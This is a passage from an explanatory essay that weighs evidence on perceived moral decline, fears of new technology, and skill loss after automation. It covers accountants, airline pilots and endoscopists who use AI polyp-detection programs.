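The sociology blog post *Bad to worse?* (Just the Social Facts, 2026) disputes a different result, that Americans have always complained at the same rate. The 177 items include more than 70 different questions, and the trend analysis ignored the differences between them. On one question that pollsters asked repeatedly, Americans' satisfaction with the country's direction in "morals and ethics" clearly fell. Answers to another, about whether moral values were getting better or worse, showed no clear trend. Most people still report a decline, but the rate of complaint may have risen.

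Alexander's main objection was that people may mean different things by "morality". Someone born in 1940 may have learned that it meant going to church, staying chaste until marriage and working hard. By 2020, church membership in the United States had fallen from 75% to 50%, so by that person's standards morality really had declined. If everyone judges by the standards of their own childhood, this would also explain why people say the decline began when they were born.

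Mastroianni had answered this on his blog before Alexander raised it. He wrote that the results are the same when the questions mention kindness, honesty or respect instead of morality. When pollsters ask for examples of moral decline, people mostly mention disrespect and lying leaders. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 283*, Alexander admitted that he had missed this reply, but he still thought the paper implied more than it had shown. He also doubted that "kind" means the same thing in different eras. The biblical Abraham fed every guest who came to his door, but he also kept slaves and sent one of them into the desert with the child he had fathered. Alexander thinks a Bronze Age Hebrew would call Abraham kinder than modern people, while most modern people would call him less kind.

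An experiment with language models shows that encountering the attitudes of another time can greatly change people's belief in moral decline. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had 240 people talk with a model and predict its moral opinions, for example about a married woman who takes a paid job when her husband can already support the household. About half used a model trained only on text from before 1930, and the rest used GPT-5.5. At the start, both groups thought that people a century ago had cared more about being kind and honest than people do today. Among those who used the pre-1930 model, the rating for people a century ago fell from 5.49 to 4.66 out of 7, and the perceived decline disappeared. Among those who used GPT-5.5, the perceived decline hardly changed.

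The participants' new opinion is not necessarily more accurate. The old model reflects what people published, and opinions about working wives are weak evidence of how people treated their neighbours. Participants also lowered their rating of people twenty years ago, although the old model contains no information about that period. But if a session of about twenty minutes can remove a belief about the past, the belief probably rested on little evidence.

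Together, these studies give good reason to think that people would report a moral decline whether or not one had happened. The evidence that no decline has happened is weaker, especially for the years before 2000.

### Children, novels and the radio

The people most familiar with something valuable may be especially likely to think it is disappearing. In *Kids these days*, Protzko and Schooler (2019) asked American adults to compare today's children with children when they were young themselves. Well-read adults were especially likely to say children no longer enjoy reading, and adults who strongly respected authority were especially likely to say children no longer respect their elders. More intelligent adults tended to think children were becoming less intelligent, although measured intelligence in the United States had been rising.

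Protzko and Schooler suggest that people remember the children of the past as similar to their own present selves. To test this, they gave 1,500 adults a reading test and then told them, at random, that they had scored in the top or bottom 15% of the population. People told they had done badly remembered enjoying reading less as children, which in turn weakened their belief that children today enjoy reading less than children used to. This indirect effect was very small, and they found no direct effect of the false scores on that belief.

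This makes it difficult to choose witnesses. A keen reader is well placed to notice if children stop enjoying books, but is also more likely than other people to believe it when it isn't true. Protzko and Schooler accept that some of the declines may be real. They point out that people have made the same complaints for 2,500 years, and that such a long decline is implausible. That is a good reason to distrust these complaints in general, but a particular one could still be true.

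People make similar complaints about new technologies. Protzko and Schooler (2023), in *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous*, gave another 1,500 adults a list of 24 technologies and social changes and asked them to tick any that were contributing to a decline among the young. Social media was ticked by 73% of participants, radio by 5% and novels by 2%. People were 56% more likely to blame something if they had not grown up with it. The analysis compared each person's answers about different items, so a generally gloomy view of the young does not explain the result.

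The obvious explanation for this result is that people fear what they do not know, but it could also come from a shifting baseline like the one in fisheries, if people who grew up with a technology do not know what it replaced. Protzko and Schooler take no position on whether any of the harms are real. They quote Socrates' warning that writing would "create forgetfulness in the learners' souls", which hardly anyone worries about now. Socrates may have been wrong, or people may have lost a kind of memory and no longer notice that it is gone.

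Research does not usually settle whether a new technology is harmful before the worry about it passes. In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, Orben (2020) describes the American paediatrician Mary Preston, who studied hundreds of children in 1941 and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. Similar fears followed about comic books, television, video games and social media. In Orben's account, the public becomes alarmed about a new technology, and politicians take up the concern and ask scientists for answers. The scientists have little theory to carry over from the last technology, so they start again with broad questions, such as whether it harms children in general. By the time they reach better questions about which children and which uses, public attention has moved to a newer technology.

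Fears about the radio therefore faded without anyone having to refute them. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* suggests that some current concerns about AI may likewise subside as people get used to the technology. They may well, but justified concerns would also subside if people adapted to the loss. Waiting for firm evidence is also risky. Orben cites David Collingridge's argument that by the time a technology's unwanted effects become apparent, society has adjusted to it so thoroughly that controlling it is slow and expensive.

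### Measurements at both dates

Testimony that things used to be better is therefore weak evidence until someone checks it against measurements from both periods, but it is a reason to look for those measurements. Asking about specific details will probably give better clues than asking about people in general. For example, a retired clerk's estimate of how many letters she drafted each week is easier to check than her opinion that clerks used to write well.

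Repeated measurements can also miss a decline if people's standards fall along with the thing they are judging. Mastroianni and Gilbert use traffic as an example. If people in Los Angeles called the traffic "heavy" in both 1942 and 2022, it would be a mistake to conclude that it had not increased. Similarly, people who are used to rudeness may say that others treat them with respect, just as their parents did. The researchers reply that most of their items concern specific acts, such as assault or letting a stranger go first, and that words like "stranger" and "line" have not changed their meaning. This is a reasonable answer for those items, but even specific acts can become rarer for reasons unrelated to morality. For example, one item is about how often people have carried a stranger's belongings, such as a suitcase, and fewer strangers need that help now that suitcases have wheels.

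Standards do change within the period that most of these surveys cover. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* compares ratings of how appropriate everyday behaviour is, collected in more than twenty societies in 2000–2003 and again more recently. If people now accept behaviour that they would once have found rude, a steady level of reported respect could hide a change in how they treat one another.

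When the work itself survives, researchers can avoid part of this problem. They could take letters that clerks wrote in 2015, give today's clerks the same task, and ask readers to mark both sets together without knowing the dates. The readers would then judge all the letters by the same standard, without relying on memory. But that standard would be today's, so they would overlook any merit that people no longer recognize.

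## Accountants and pilots: skills found missing when automation stopped

Surviving letters and drafts show what people produced, but not what they could have done without their tools. Finding that out requires taking the tools away. An accounting firm in Finland unintentionally ran this test in 2015, when it stopped using a program that had handled part of its accountants' work for years. The accountants could not do that work properly themselves.

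Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues heard about this while interviewing the firm's staff about automation in general, and went back to find out what had happened. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018) reports what they found. Their later paper, *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), adds interviews up to 2020 and a fuller explanation.

### How the accountants lost track of their own work

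The program handled fixed assets, such as buildings, machinery and cars. A company spreads the cost of such an asset over several years, which accountants call depreciation. In Finland, the depreciation in a company's accounts can differ from that in its tax return. If a company writes €20,000 a year off a machine in its accounts but only €15,000 for tax, the difference after three years is €15,000. Unless someone tracks it, the figures will stop matching. The official rules give little practical guidance, so accountants mostly learn this work by doing it.

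The firm had used the program for more than a decade according to the first paper, and for seven years, from 2008, according to the second. The accountants entered the price of each asset and the method of depreciation, and the program calculated the rest and produced a copy of the completed tax form.

The program was very reliable. The manual reports had often contained errors, and the accountants regularly had to deal with the tax office about them. The program almost ended these exchanges. When the tax office did ask a question, the program's report often already contained the answer, and an accountant whom the researchers call Mary simply pasted it into her reply.

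The accountants therefore had little reason to pay attention. The program could show how it had calculated its figures, but they rarely looked. They sent its reports to the tax office unchecked, despite being legally responsible for the contents. Another accountant, Amy, often stopped listening during training sessions on new tax rules because the supplier would build the changes into the program anyway.

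Accountants who had once done the work by hand gradually forgot parts of it, and others never learned it. Amy had not managed fixed assets before the firm adopted the program, so her problem was more never-skilling than deskilling.

Meanwhile, the firm saw only improvements: reports had fewer errors, and the accountants had more time for other tasks. Managers had made one accountant responsible for keeping the others' knowledge up to date, but they only encouraged the rest to attend outside training and never tested them. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe a vicious circle in which the accountants' fading knowledge made manual work harder, which made them depend on the program even more. The safeguards may have contributed to this dependence, because the accountants felt safer relying on a program whose explanations they could consult if needed.

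In 2015 managers moved the firm's accounting onto a single system to simplify its IT. The new system had no special functions for fixed assets, and the accountant responsible for everyone's knowledge left soon afterwards. The other accountants had asked for certain features, but could not list everything they needed because they did not know everything the old program did. The planners left out one function as a "luxury feature", but it turned out to allocate the differences between the accounts and the tax figures.

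Nobody allocated them by hand either. Months passed before clients and the tax office began asking why the figures did not match, and one client asked how it could trust the firm's figures at all. The firm had to bring in consultants from the old program's supplier to trace the errors.

### What the interviews can show

The errors do not prove that anyone had forgotten anything, because errors were also common before the firm had the program. The researchers did not test the accountants' skills before or after the change. They relied on interviewees' memories, and only four interviewees had experienced the loss themselves. Two of them had joined the department at about the time the program arrived, so they had less skill to lose.

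The strongest evidence is that the accountants left out an essential step and did not know it existed. The head of the accounting centre, who had kept her own skills, also noticed a gap when she asked an accountant where some numbers in a tax report came from. The accountant said they came from the program's report. A manager could have asked that question in any year before 2015, with almost no effort.

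The accountants regretted losing the program and asked the firm to build its functions into the new system. Their manager thought that having to understand the work again might be a good "return to the roots", but said automation was the way to go because profit margins were so thin. Rinta-Kahila's *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* (2024) reports that he still considered the program highly beneficial and blamed complacency for the trouble. People can evidently lose a skill, suffer for it, and still prefer the tool that replaced it, so asking the accountants whether they regretted automation would have been a less useful way to detect the loss.

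The firm regained much of the skill. Accountants studied the tax rules, went through old client records they could still open in the discontinued program, and used its spreadsheets to work out how it had calculated its figures. Managers made training compulsory this time. By mid-2017 the accountants' skills were clearly improving. But they had help from a supplier that still employed experts, and from colleagues who had learned the work before the program arrived. If a whole profession stopped practising a skill at once, its members would have fewer people to ask.

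### Testing pilots before the automation fails

A pilot's loss of skill can kill people, rather than just cost a client money as an accountant's might, so aviation authorities test what pilots can do before automation fails. The research goes back at least to 1971, when Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly by instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. They had kept most of their ability to read the instruments and handle the controls, but had become much worse at recalling procedures, doing mental calculations and keeping track of where the aircraft was.

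Airline pilots fly regularly, but computers do much of the flying. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested whether this affects pilots' skills in a similar way to not flying. They put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying experience, in a NASA simulator for about five hours each. The pilots flew with different amounts of automation while the researchers recorded every significant departure from the assigned course, speed or altitude. A departure from the assigned altitude counted as significant if it exceeded 300 feet.

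The pilots' hand-eye skills were mostly intact. Only two of the 16 said they at least sometimes practised with all the automatic flying aids switched off, yet the group made few serious errors when they had to fly that way. In one phase of flight they controlled their speed better with no aids than with some switched on, perhaps because the partial automation confused them.

Their navigation was much worse. Normally, a flight computer tracks the route and directs the aircraft along it. The researchers asked the pilots to do this themselves with conventional radio equipment, which they had all learned to use in training but no longer practised using. Nearly all could operate the equipment, but seven misjudged the point where they should have abandoned the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum safe altitude. Only one pilot made no errors of this kind.

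Casner and colleagues also made instruments fail, after switching off the warnings that would normally have alerted the pilots. In the first two failures, other cockpit instruments still gave correct readings. In the third, every airspeed reading was wrong.

| Failure | Pilots who said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Flew off course or near a stall | Diagnosed the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
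| Altimeter | 16 of 16 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| Heading indicator | 15 | 10 | 6 | 9 |
| All airspeed readings | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

Almost all the pilots noticed a problem, but many did not identify it in time to avoid the consequences. In the airspeed failure, half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times, and one did so 13 times.

The researchers also interrupted the pilots about every two minutes to ask what they were thinking about. Pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on, and 7% of the time when they flew without aids. Those whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that whether pilots keep their cognitive skills may depend on how closely they follow what the automation is doing. The accountants, similarly,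 could have read their program's explanations of its calculations.

This is plausible, but the study does not establish it. The researchers tested each pilot only once, with no earlier scores and no comparison group of pilots who had flown without automation. They inferred from the pilots' accounts of their training that the pilots had forgotten things, but three of the 16 did not recall much early training in handling puzzling instrument readings. The correlations are also imprecise because there were so few pilots, and some people's minds may wander more whatever they are doing. The study does show directly that experienced pilots who flew safely every week could not reliably do certain things without help.

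In Inside Science, Casner compares hand-eye skills to riding a bike but says cognitive skill "requires you to stop and think". If that difference holds in other fields, people who rely on generative AI may keep their typing speed but lose the ability to work out why an answer is wrong. Casner and colleagues warn that even hand-eye skills last only if people first learn them well, so their results may not apply to pilots who train with less manual flying.

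### An accident and the rules on manual flying

In June 2009 a failure much like the third one in the simulator led to a crash that killed 228 people. Ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The crew, now flying by hand, stalled the aircraft and did not recover. France's accident investigation bureau found in its 2012 final report that the copilots had received no high-altitude training in manual handling or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues cite a study of this crash when they name skill erosion as a key reason for fatal accidents. But the bureau's finding points at least partly to never-skilling, because the copilots could not have lost skills they were never taught.

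The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) warned airlines in January 2013 that manual handling errors had increased. It thought continuous use of automatic systems could make pilots slower to recover an aircraft from trouble, although it credited those systems with improving safety. In a second alert, *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), the FAA advised airlines to encourage pilots to occasionally fly whole departures and arrivals by hand when conditions allow. The alert listed the study by Casner and colleagues as related guidance.

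The FAA's current guidance, *Flightpath Management* (2022), advises that pilots must be able to fly the aircraft by hand at any time, for an entire flight if necessary, and that airlines should evaluate this ability regularly. The guidance is advisory, but US rules require airline pilots to train in certain manual manoeuvres, such as recovering from a stall and flying without reliable airspeed readings.

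The FAA also recommends unexpected tasks, such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out without the usual guidance, because pilots have repeated the standard test exercises so many times that a good score may not reflect their underlying skill. Consistent with this, Casner and colleagues had found that pilots who at least sometimes practised instrument failures in their regular training handled the simulated failures no better than the others.

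Nobody seems to know how much manual flying is enough. The 2017 and 2022 documents both advise airlines against setting quotas, such as ten hours a month, without scientific evidence. In Europe, according to the regulator EASA, some airlines require full automation at all times except take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to switch it off whenever possible below a certain altitude.

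Pilots may get even less practice at flying by hand. According to the 2022 guidance, they usually do so only during take-off and landing. In October 2026, the FAA proposed criteria for an automatic take-off system on an Embraer passenger jet (Daleo, 2026, *FAA Proposes Criteria for Embraer E195-E2 Automated Takeoff System*). The following month, a US safety committee for general aviation, which includes private flying, warned that overreliance on autopilot and declining hand-flying skills can contribute to fatal crashes into terrain (Walsh, 2026, *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents*).

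### An outage as a test

Withdrawing a tool can reveal a loss that no indicator recorded, but relying on accidents for this has serious drawbacks. The firm discovered its problem only after it had sent out wrong figures. An outage also tests only the tasks that come up while it lasts. If the accounting program had failed for one afternoon, the accountants would probably have waited for it to come back, and no one would have learned anything about their yearly tasks. A chatbot outage of a few hours would probably reveal as little, especially if users can switch to another chatbot.

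A simulator avoids these problems because the tester can choose the task and nobody gets hurt. Aviation's clear standards also help, since 300 feet means the same to every examiner. An employer could similarly test staff without AI, or schedule some ordinary work without it, but would first have to decide what good unaided work looks like. That is fairly easy for a depreciation table and much harder for legal advice.

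### When an obsolete skill is no loss

A missing skill may not matter. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues see no problem when technology makes a skill truly obsolete, such as cursive handwriting or changing gears by hand. Keeping up a useless skill takes time that people could spend learning something better. After the program was gone, one of the accountants spent most of her time on fixed assets, which she did not consider an improvement.

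When younger surgeons began training in keyhole and robotic surgery, Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and an executive at the MetroHealth System in the United States, worried that they would not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. But he said the technology improved, and surgeons learned to deal with many complications without open surgery. "Now, 15, 20 years later, they don't need to open the belly," he said at a conference covered in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026).

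Whether patients are safer depends on how often surgeons still have to switch from keyhole to open surgery, and how often the switch goes badly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that surgeons once had to switch in 100 of every 2,000 operations, and that 2% of those cases went badly, harming two patients. If better instruments reduce the 100 cases to two, but half now go badly because surgeons are out of practice, only one patient is harmed, so patients are safer even though surgeons have lost most of the skill. But if the instruments reduce the 100 cases only to ten, five patients are harmed.

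Chehade gave no figures of this kind, so his example shows how a fallback can become less necessary, but it doesn't show that losing it was harmless in the meantime. He also said that people have to work towards such solutions.

The objection holds if no one will ever need the skill as a fallback and it has no other value. The accountants needed their skill as soon as their managers changed systems, although the old program had not broken down or made a mistake. Even when a tool is perfectly reliable, people may still need the fallback if someone may later withdraw the tool, raise its price or replace it.

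The accountants' skill also failed the second condition, because they needed it to check reports for which they were legally responsible and to tell the planners what the new system had to do. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues add that a firm without its own expertise has less bargaining power with its supplier. The FAA considers manual flying the foundation for a pilot's other technical skills, which would make it valuable even on flights where the autopilot never fails. Even cursive may still have some value for someone who wants to read her grandmother's letters.

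This second condition may be especially hard to meet with generative AI. Rinta-Kahila, interviewed in *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), called it "the first technology that automates various cognitive faculties around thinking and interpretation". The uses of changing gears by hand are fairly easy to list, but interpretation is useful in almost everything people do, including deciding whether to trust the tool. Someone who calls interpretation obsolete in one task would therefore also have to consider what else that task kept in practice.

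Finding out whether a fallback has become unnecessary also takes time. Chehade was speaking 15 to 20 years after he began to worry, and by then a surgeon who had never learned open surgery could be halfway through a career. Researchers can get some evidence much sooner if people still do part of the work unaided, as endoscopists in Poland did after their clinics introduced AI.

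## Colonoscopy: testing whether doctors lose skill after using AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist examines the large bowel with a flexible camera, looking mainly for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer if they aren't removed. Endoscopists miss 20% to 26% of adenomas in routine practice, and they miss small or flat ones more often than others, according to *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection*, a 2026 review.

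Nobody can grade a single colonoscopy, because nobody knows how many adenomas the patient has. Clinics therefore calculate an adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. The rate depends on the patients as well as the doctor, since men and older people have more adenomas. Over many patients it is still a useful proxy for skill, because patients of doctors with high rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. Clinics recorded what their doctors found before AI arrived, so they had the earlier measurements that the Finnish accounting firm lacked.

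The AI is a computer-aided detection program, which analyses the camera's video during the examination and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp (a growth on the bowel lining). Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas, one kind of polyp, in 44.7% of patients when they used such a program and 36.7% when they did not. Results in everyday practice are less consistent, and a three-month trial at Zhou's hospital found no significant difference.

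If a clinic leaves the program on all the time, its records show only what doctors and program achieve together.

### A fall in detection at four Polish clinics

Four clinics in Poland also had records of unassisted work, because they were in a trial that switched the program on for some days and off for others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) used the days without AI to look for deskilling. The clinics introduced the program between 25 November and 14 December 2021. The study compared unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before with unassisted ones from the three months after, leaving out the first 100 at each clinic while the doctors got used to the program. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

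Before the AI program arrived, doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%).

The researchers also express this change as an odds ratio. The odds are the number of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma divided by the number in whom they did not. The odds were 226 to 569, or 0.40, before AI and 145 to 503, or 0.29, afterwards, which gives an odds ratio of about 0.73. A ratio of 1 would mean no change. The odds fell by about 27%, while the detection rate fell by 21%. When Budzyń and colleagues allowed for the patients' age and sex and for differences between the doctors, the ratio became 0.69, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 0.89, the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. For doctors who started with a detection rate of 28.4%, this range corresponds to a new rate between about 17%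 and 26%, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation for the fall.

### What else changed that winter

Ruling out chance does not show that AI caused the drop, because the study compares two periods, and anything else that changed between them could also have lowered the rate.

Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which should lower detection, and more of them were men, which should raise it. The researchers adjusted for both, but they divided age only into under 60 and 60 or over, and they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy. Poland had also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. This gave the clinics room to take more people from their waiting lists, and the total number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The additional patients may have had fewer adenomas.

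On days when the program was on, the same doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without help in the autumn. This makes it more plausible that the winter's patients had fewer adenomas, because detection would then fall on both kinds of day and the program would make up part of the difference. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the doctors got worse and the program only partly compensated. They add that earlier randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI for the same reason, if the doctors in the unassisted group had already become used to it. Zhou finds this claim about the trials hard to support without knowing whether those doctors had used AI before.

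Both readings fit the three rates, 28.4%, 22.4% and 25.3%. Choosing between them would require a fourth rate, which is how often similar doctors who had never used the program found adenomas that winter. The study had no such comparison group. Differences in the clinics' starting dates couldn't provide one either, because all four started within three weeks of one another. Every clinic's "before" period was therefore autumn and its "after" period was mostly winter, so a seasonal change or a national trend would look the same as an effect of AI.

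The doctors were also busier. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that fatigue or lack of time could have lowered detection. Data from Montreal in *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* count slightly against this. Doctors working without AI there found adenomas about as often late in their daily schedule (40.9%) as early in it (39.4%). With AI, their rate dropped from 49.9% to 39.9%. But these data cover changes within a normal day, whereas the doctors in Poland had several months of extra work. The Polish records lacked withdrawal times (how long a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out), so no one can check whether the doctors had begun to hurry.

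The fall was also uneven. The five women endoscopists' detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could easily be chance. Based on these rates, the five women account for about two-thirds of the drop in detections. Detection fell most at clinics that started with high rates, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. That could explain why detection fell more at some clinics than others, but it explains the overall fall only if detection across the four clinics happened to be unusually good that autumn.

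The number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell by a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, as did the detection rate, though the fall in adenomas per colonoscopy just missed statistical significance. Advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, stayed level at 0.062 and 0.063 per colonoscopy, but they are so rare that the study could have missed a fall of almost half. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) objects that the lack of a significant fall in either number is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The objection seems weaker than it first appears, because the doctors may have lost some ability to find small adenomas and kept their ability to find dangerous ones, or the numbers may be too small to tell.

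### Lost skill or changed habits

Osmani also doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months. He thought they might only have changed their habits. Similarly, Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who regularly get help become less motivated and less focused when they have to decide alone. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less while using a detection program, and another in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support.

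In a letter published under the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe a less worrying possibility, which they call skill reallocation. Doctors who can rely on the program to point out polyps may spend less effort scanning each image and more on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. Van de Sande and colleagues think this shift becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the program is off or wrong.

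The Polish study could not show whether the doctors had forgotten how to search or had stopped searching so hard, because the doctors kept going back to the program. The effect on a patient examined on a day without AI is the same either way, but the remedy is very different. A lost skill would need retraining, whereas the habit of searching hard may return within days of switching the program off for good.

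Yuichi Mori and two of his co-authors on the Polish study replied to van de Sande and colleagues and other correspondents. They described the study as hypothesis-generating and asked for trials with control conditions. Mori also worked on the next study, which had a different result.

### No significant fall in Norway

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues planned their study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), before collecting the data. Between November 2021 and June 2025, 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had a detection program, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Six were experienced (more than 1,000 colonoscopies each) and seven were less experienced (between 100 and 1,000).

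The experienced doctors' results hardly changed. They found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of patients before using the program, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% afterwards. The odds ratio for the last phase compared with the first was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. Between those two phases, rates fell for three of the six doctors and rose for the other three.

The less experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had the program, and was 36.3% after they lost it. The odds ratio for after compared with before, which takes account of who did the examinations, is only 1.03, with an interval from 0.79 to 1.34, so it does not show that they kept much of the gain. The group's average was higher after than before because three doctors whose rates had been relatively low did only 14 to 25 colonoscopies each in the last phase, which raised the average without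 anyone improving.

The ratio of 1.03 does not account for differences between patients, however. In the last phase, the less experienced doctors saw older patients and fewer with inflammatory bowel disease, in whom doctors found large polyps less often. Both changes should have made polyps easier to find, so adjusting for them would probably push the ratio below 1.03. These doctors were also still gaining experience during their roughly two years in the study, which could have masked some loss of skill caused by AI. The experienced group gives a clearer test of deskilling, and other evidence is needed to show what trainees fail to learn.

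### How far the two studies disagree

| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted work after AI | On days without AI, while doctors used it on other days | After researchers removed AI altogether |
| Measure | At least one adenoma or cancer | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more, with size judged by eye |
| Patients | Diagnostic patients, without inflammatory bowel disease | Routine outpatients, some with inflammatory bowel disease |
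| Experienced doctors | 19 | 6 |
| Their rate before and after | 28.4% and 22.4% | 28.3% and 27.2% |
| Odds ratio (95% interval) | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

The two studies in the last row are compatible with the same amount of deskilling, because their intervals overlap between 0.76 and 0.89. For doctors who start at about 28%, that range means a fall of roughly two to five percentage points. A rough calculation from the two intervals suggests that chance would produce a gap this large about 7% of the time if the true effects were equal. The Norwegian result makes a fall as large as the Polish estimate unlikely for the Norwegian doctors under the conditions studied, but it does not rule out a smaller fall that would still matter to patients.

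Timing could also explain the disagreement between the studies, if it is real. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once doctors no longer have the program. If so, the Polish study measured doctors when their skill was lowest, and the Norwegian study averaged over a period long enough for them to recover. This fits Osmani's idea of changed habits, but it remains a conjecture until someone tracks detection from the first day after the program is removed.

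The difference in measures could also matter. The Norwegian researchers used larger polyps because the national registry records them without waiting for laboratory results. Their measure includes serrated lesions, growths that can also lead to cancer and that the Polish detection rate leaves out. But it misses adenomas smaller than 5 mm. If AI mainly makes doctors less attentive to tiny growths, only the Polish measure would show the change.

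Finally, the program had not helped the experienced Norwegian doctors. Some endoscopists found its sound disturbing, and Pedersen and colleagues think the experienced ones may have been reluctant to use it effectively. People who pay little attention to a tool are unlikely to become dependent on it, so the result is more reassuring about doctors like these than about doctors who rely on a program because it works well for them.

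### Three years in Japan

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed 53 endoscopists at one Japanese centre from 2021 to 2023, which left far more time for a decline to appear than in the first two studies. Half the centre's examination rooms had the AI program, so the doctors worked both with and without it, as in Poland. The researchers matched 2,356 patients from the rooms with AI to 2,356 similar patients from the other rooms. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had started with detection rates of at least 25% continued to improve, and the rest showed no significant change.

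This is evidence that alternating between assisted and unassisted work doesn't always cause a lasting decline. But the study also lacked a comparison group of doctors who never used AI, and the doctors it followed could have improved for other reasons over the three years. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) called the findings reassuring but noted that the study's authors included developers of the program.

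A later letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), pointed out that in the same data, doctors found larger adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often in the rooms without AI. The rate of invasive cancer there was more than double the rate in the rooms with AI. The letter suggests that the program may distract doctors with trivial growths. But a cancer is generally harder to overlook than a tiny adenoma, so the patients may instead have differed despite the matching. The very low p-values cited in the letter make chance an unlikely explanation, but they do not rule out a difference between the patients.

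If the letter is right, the adenoma detection rate is becoming a worse predictor of cancer. The rate predicted cancer when it reflected how thoroughly a doctor searched the whole bowel. A program that marks tiny adenomas already in view can raise the rate without making anyone search more thoroughly. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review from September 2026, notes that no randomised trial has yet shown that these programs reduce bowel cancer or deaths from it. Unassisted detection rates remain easier to interpret because no program adds to them, but a small change in them may also have little bearing on cancer if it involves only the smallest growths.

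### Other specialties

Outside colonoscopy there is hardly any direct evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and doctors' diagnostic performance, appraised nine main studies. Only the Polish colonoscopy study measured how doctors performed without AI after becoming used to it.

Strong evidence that an AI tool works can leave open whether doctors lose skill after using it, as in breast screening. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to screening with AI support or to the standard reading by two radiologists. With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, and their reading workload fell by 44%. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common. The trial measured how radiologists performed with the AI, not how well they would perform if they lost it.

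Sánchez also discusses experiments in which doctors became much less accurate when the AI made a wrong suggestion. Researchers call this automation bias, and it is easy to confuse with deskilling. A doctor may accept a wrong suggestion on the first day of using a tool, before losing any skill, so a test for deskilling has to measure how doctors perform without the AI's suggestions.

Some ways of using AI in radiology could provide such tests routinely. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, an October 2026 review of AI for finding nodules in lung scans, describes programs that show their marks from the start and others that wait until the radiologist has read the scan. With the second kind, a hospital could store the first reading and have an unassisted result for every patient. Reading took an average of 78 seconds longer per scan with these programs,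 though the increase was not statistically significant. The first reading might still underestimate the radiologist's ability, because people who know that help is coming may look less carefully.

### A trial that could settle it

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works for a time with AI and for a time without it, in random order. This would separate the effect of AI from that of the season. But crossover trials work best when the first treatment has no lasting effect, and doctors who began with AI might still be deskilled during their unassisted period. A cleaner design would randomly assign endoscopists, or whole clinics, to get the program now or a year later.

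Both groups would work some days without AI throughout the study, with patients assigned to days at random, and researchers would compare only the days without AI. Suppose that unassisted detection fell from 28% to 23% among doctors who had the program and from 28% to 26% among those still waiting for it. The second group's two-point fall would reflect the patients, the season or anything else that affected everyone, so the other three points of the first group's fall would be attributed to AI. The Polish study had no second group to compare, so it could measure only the total fall.

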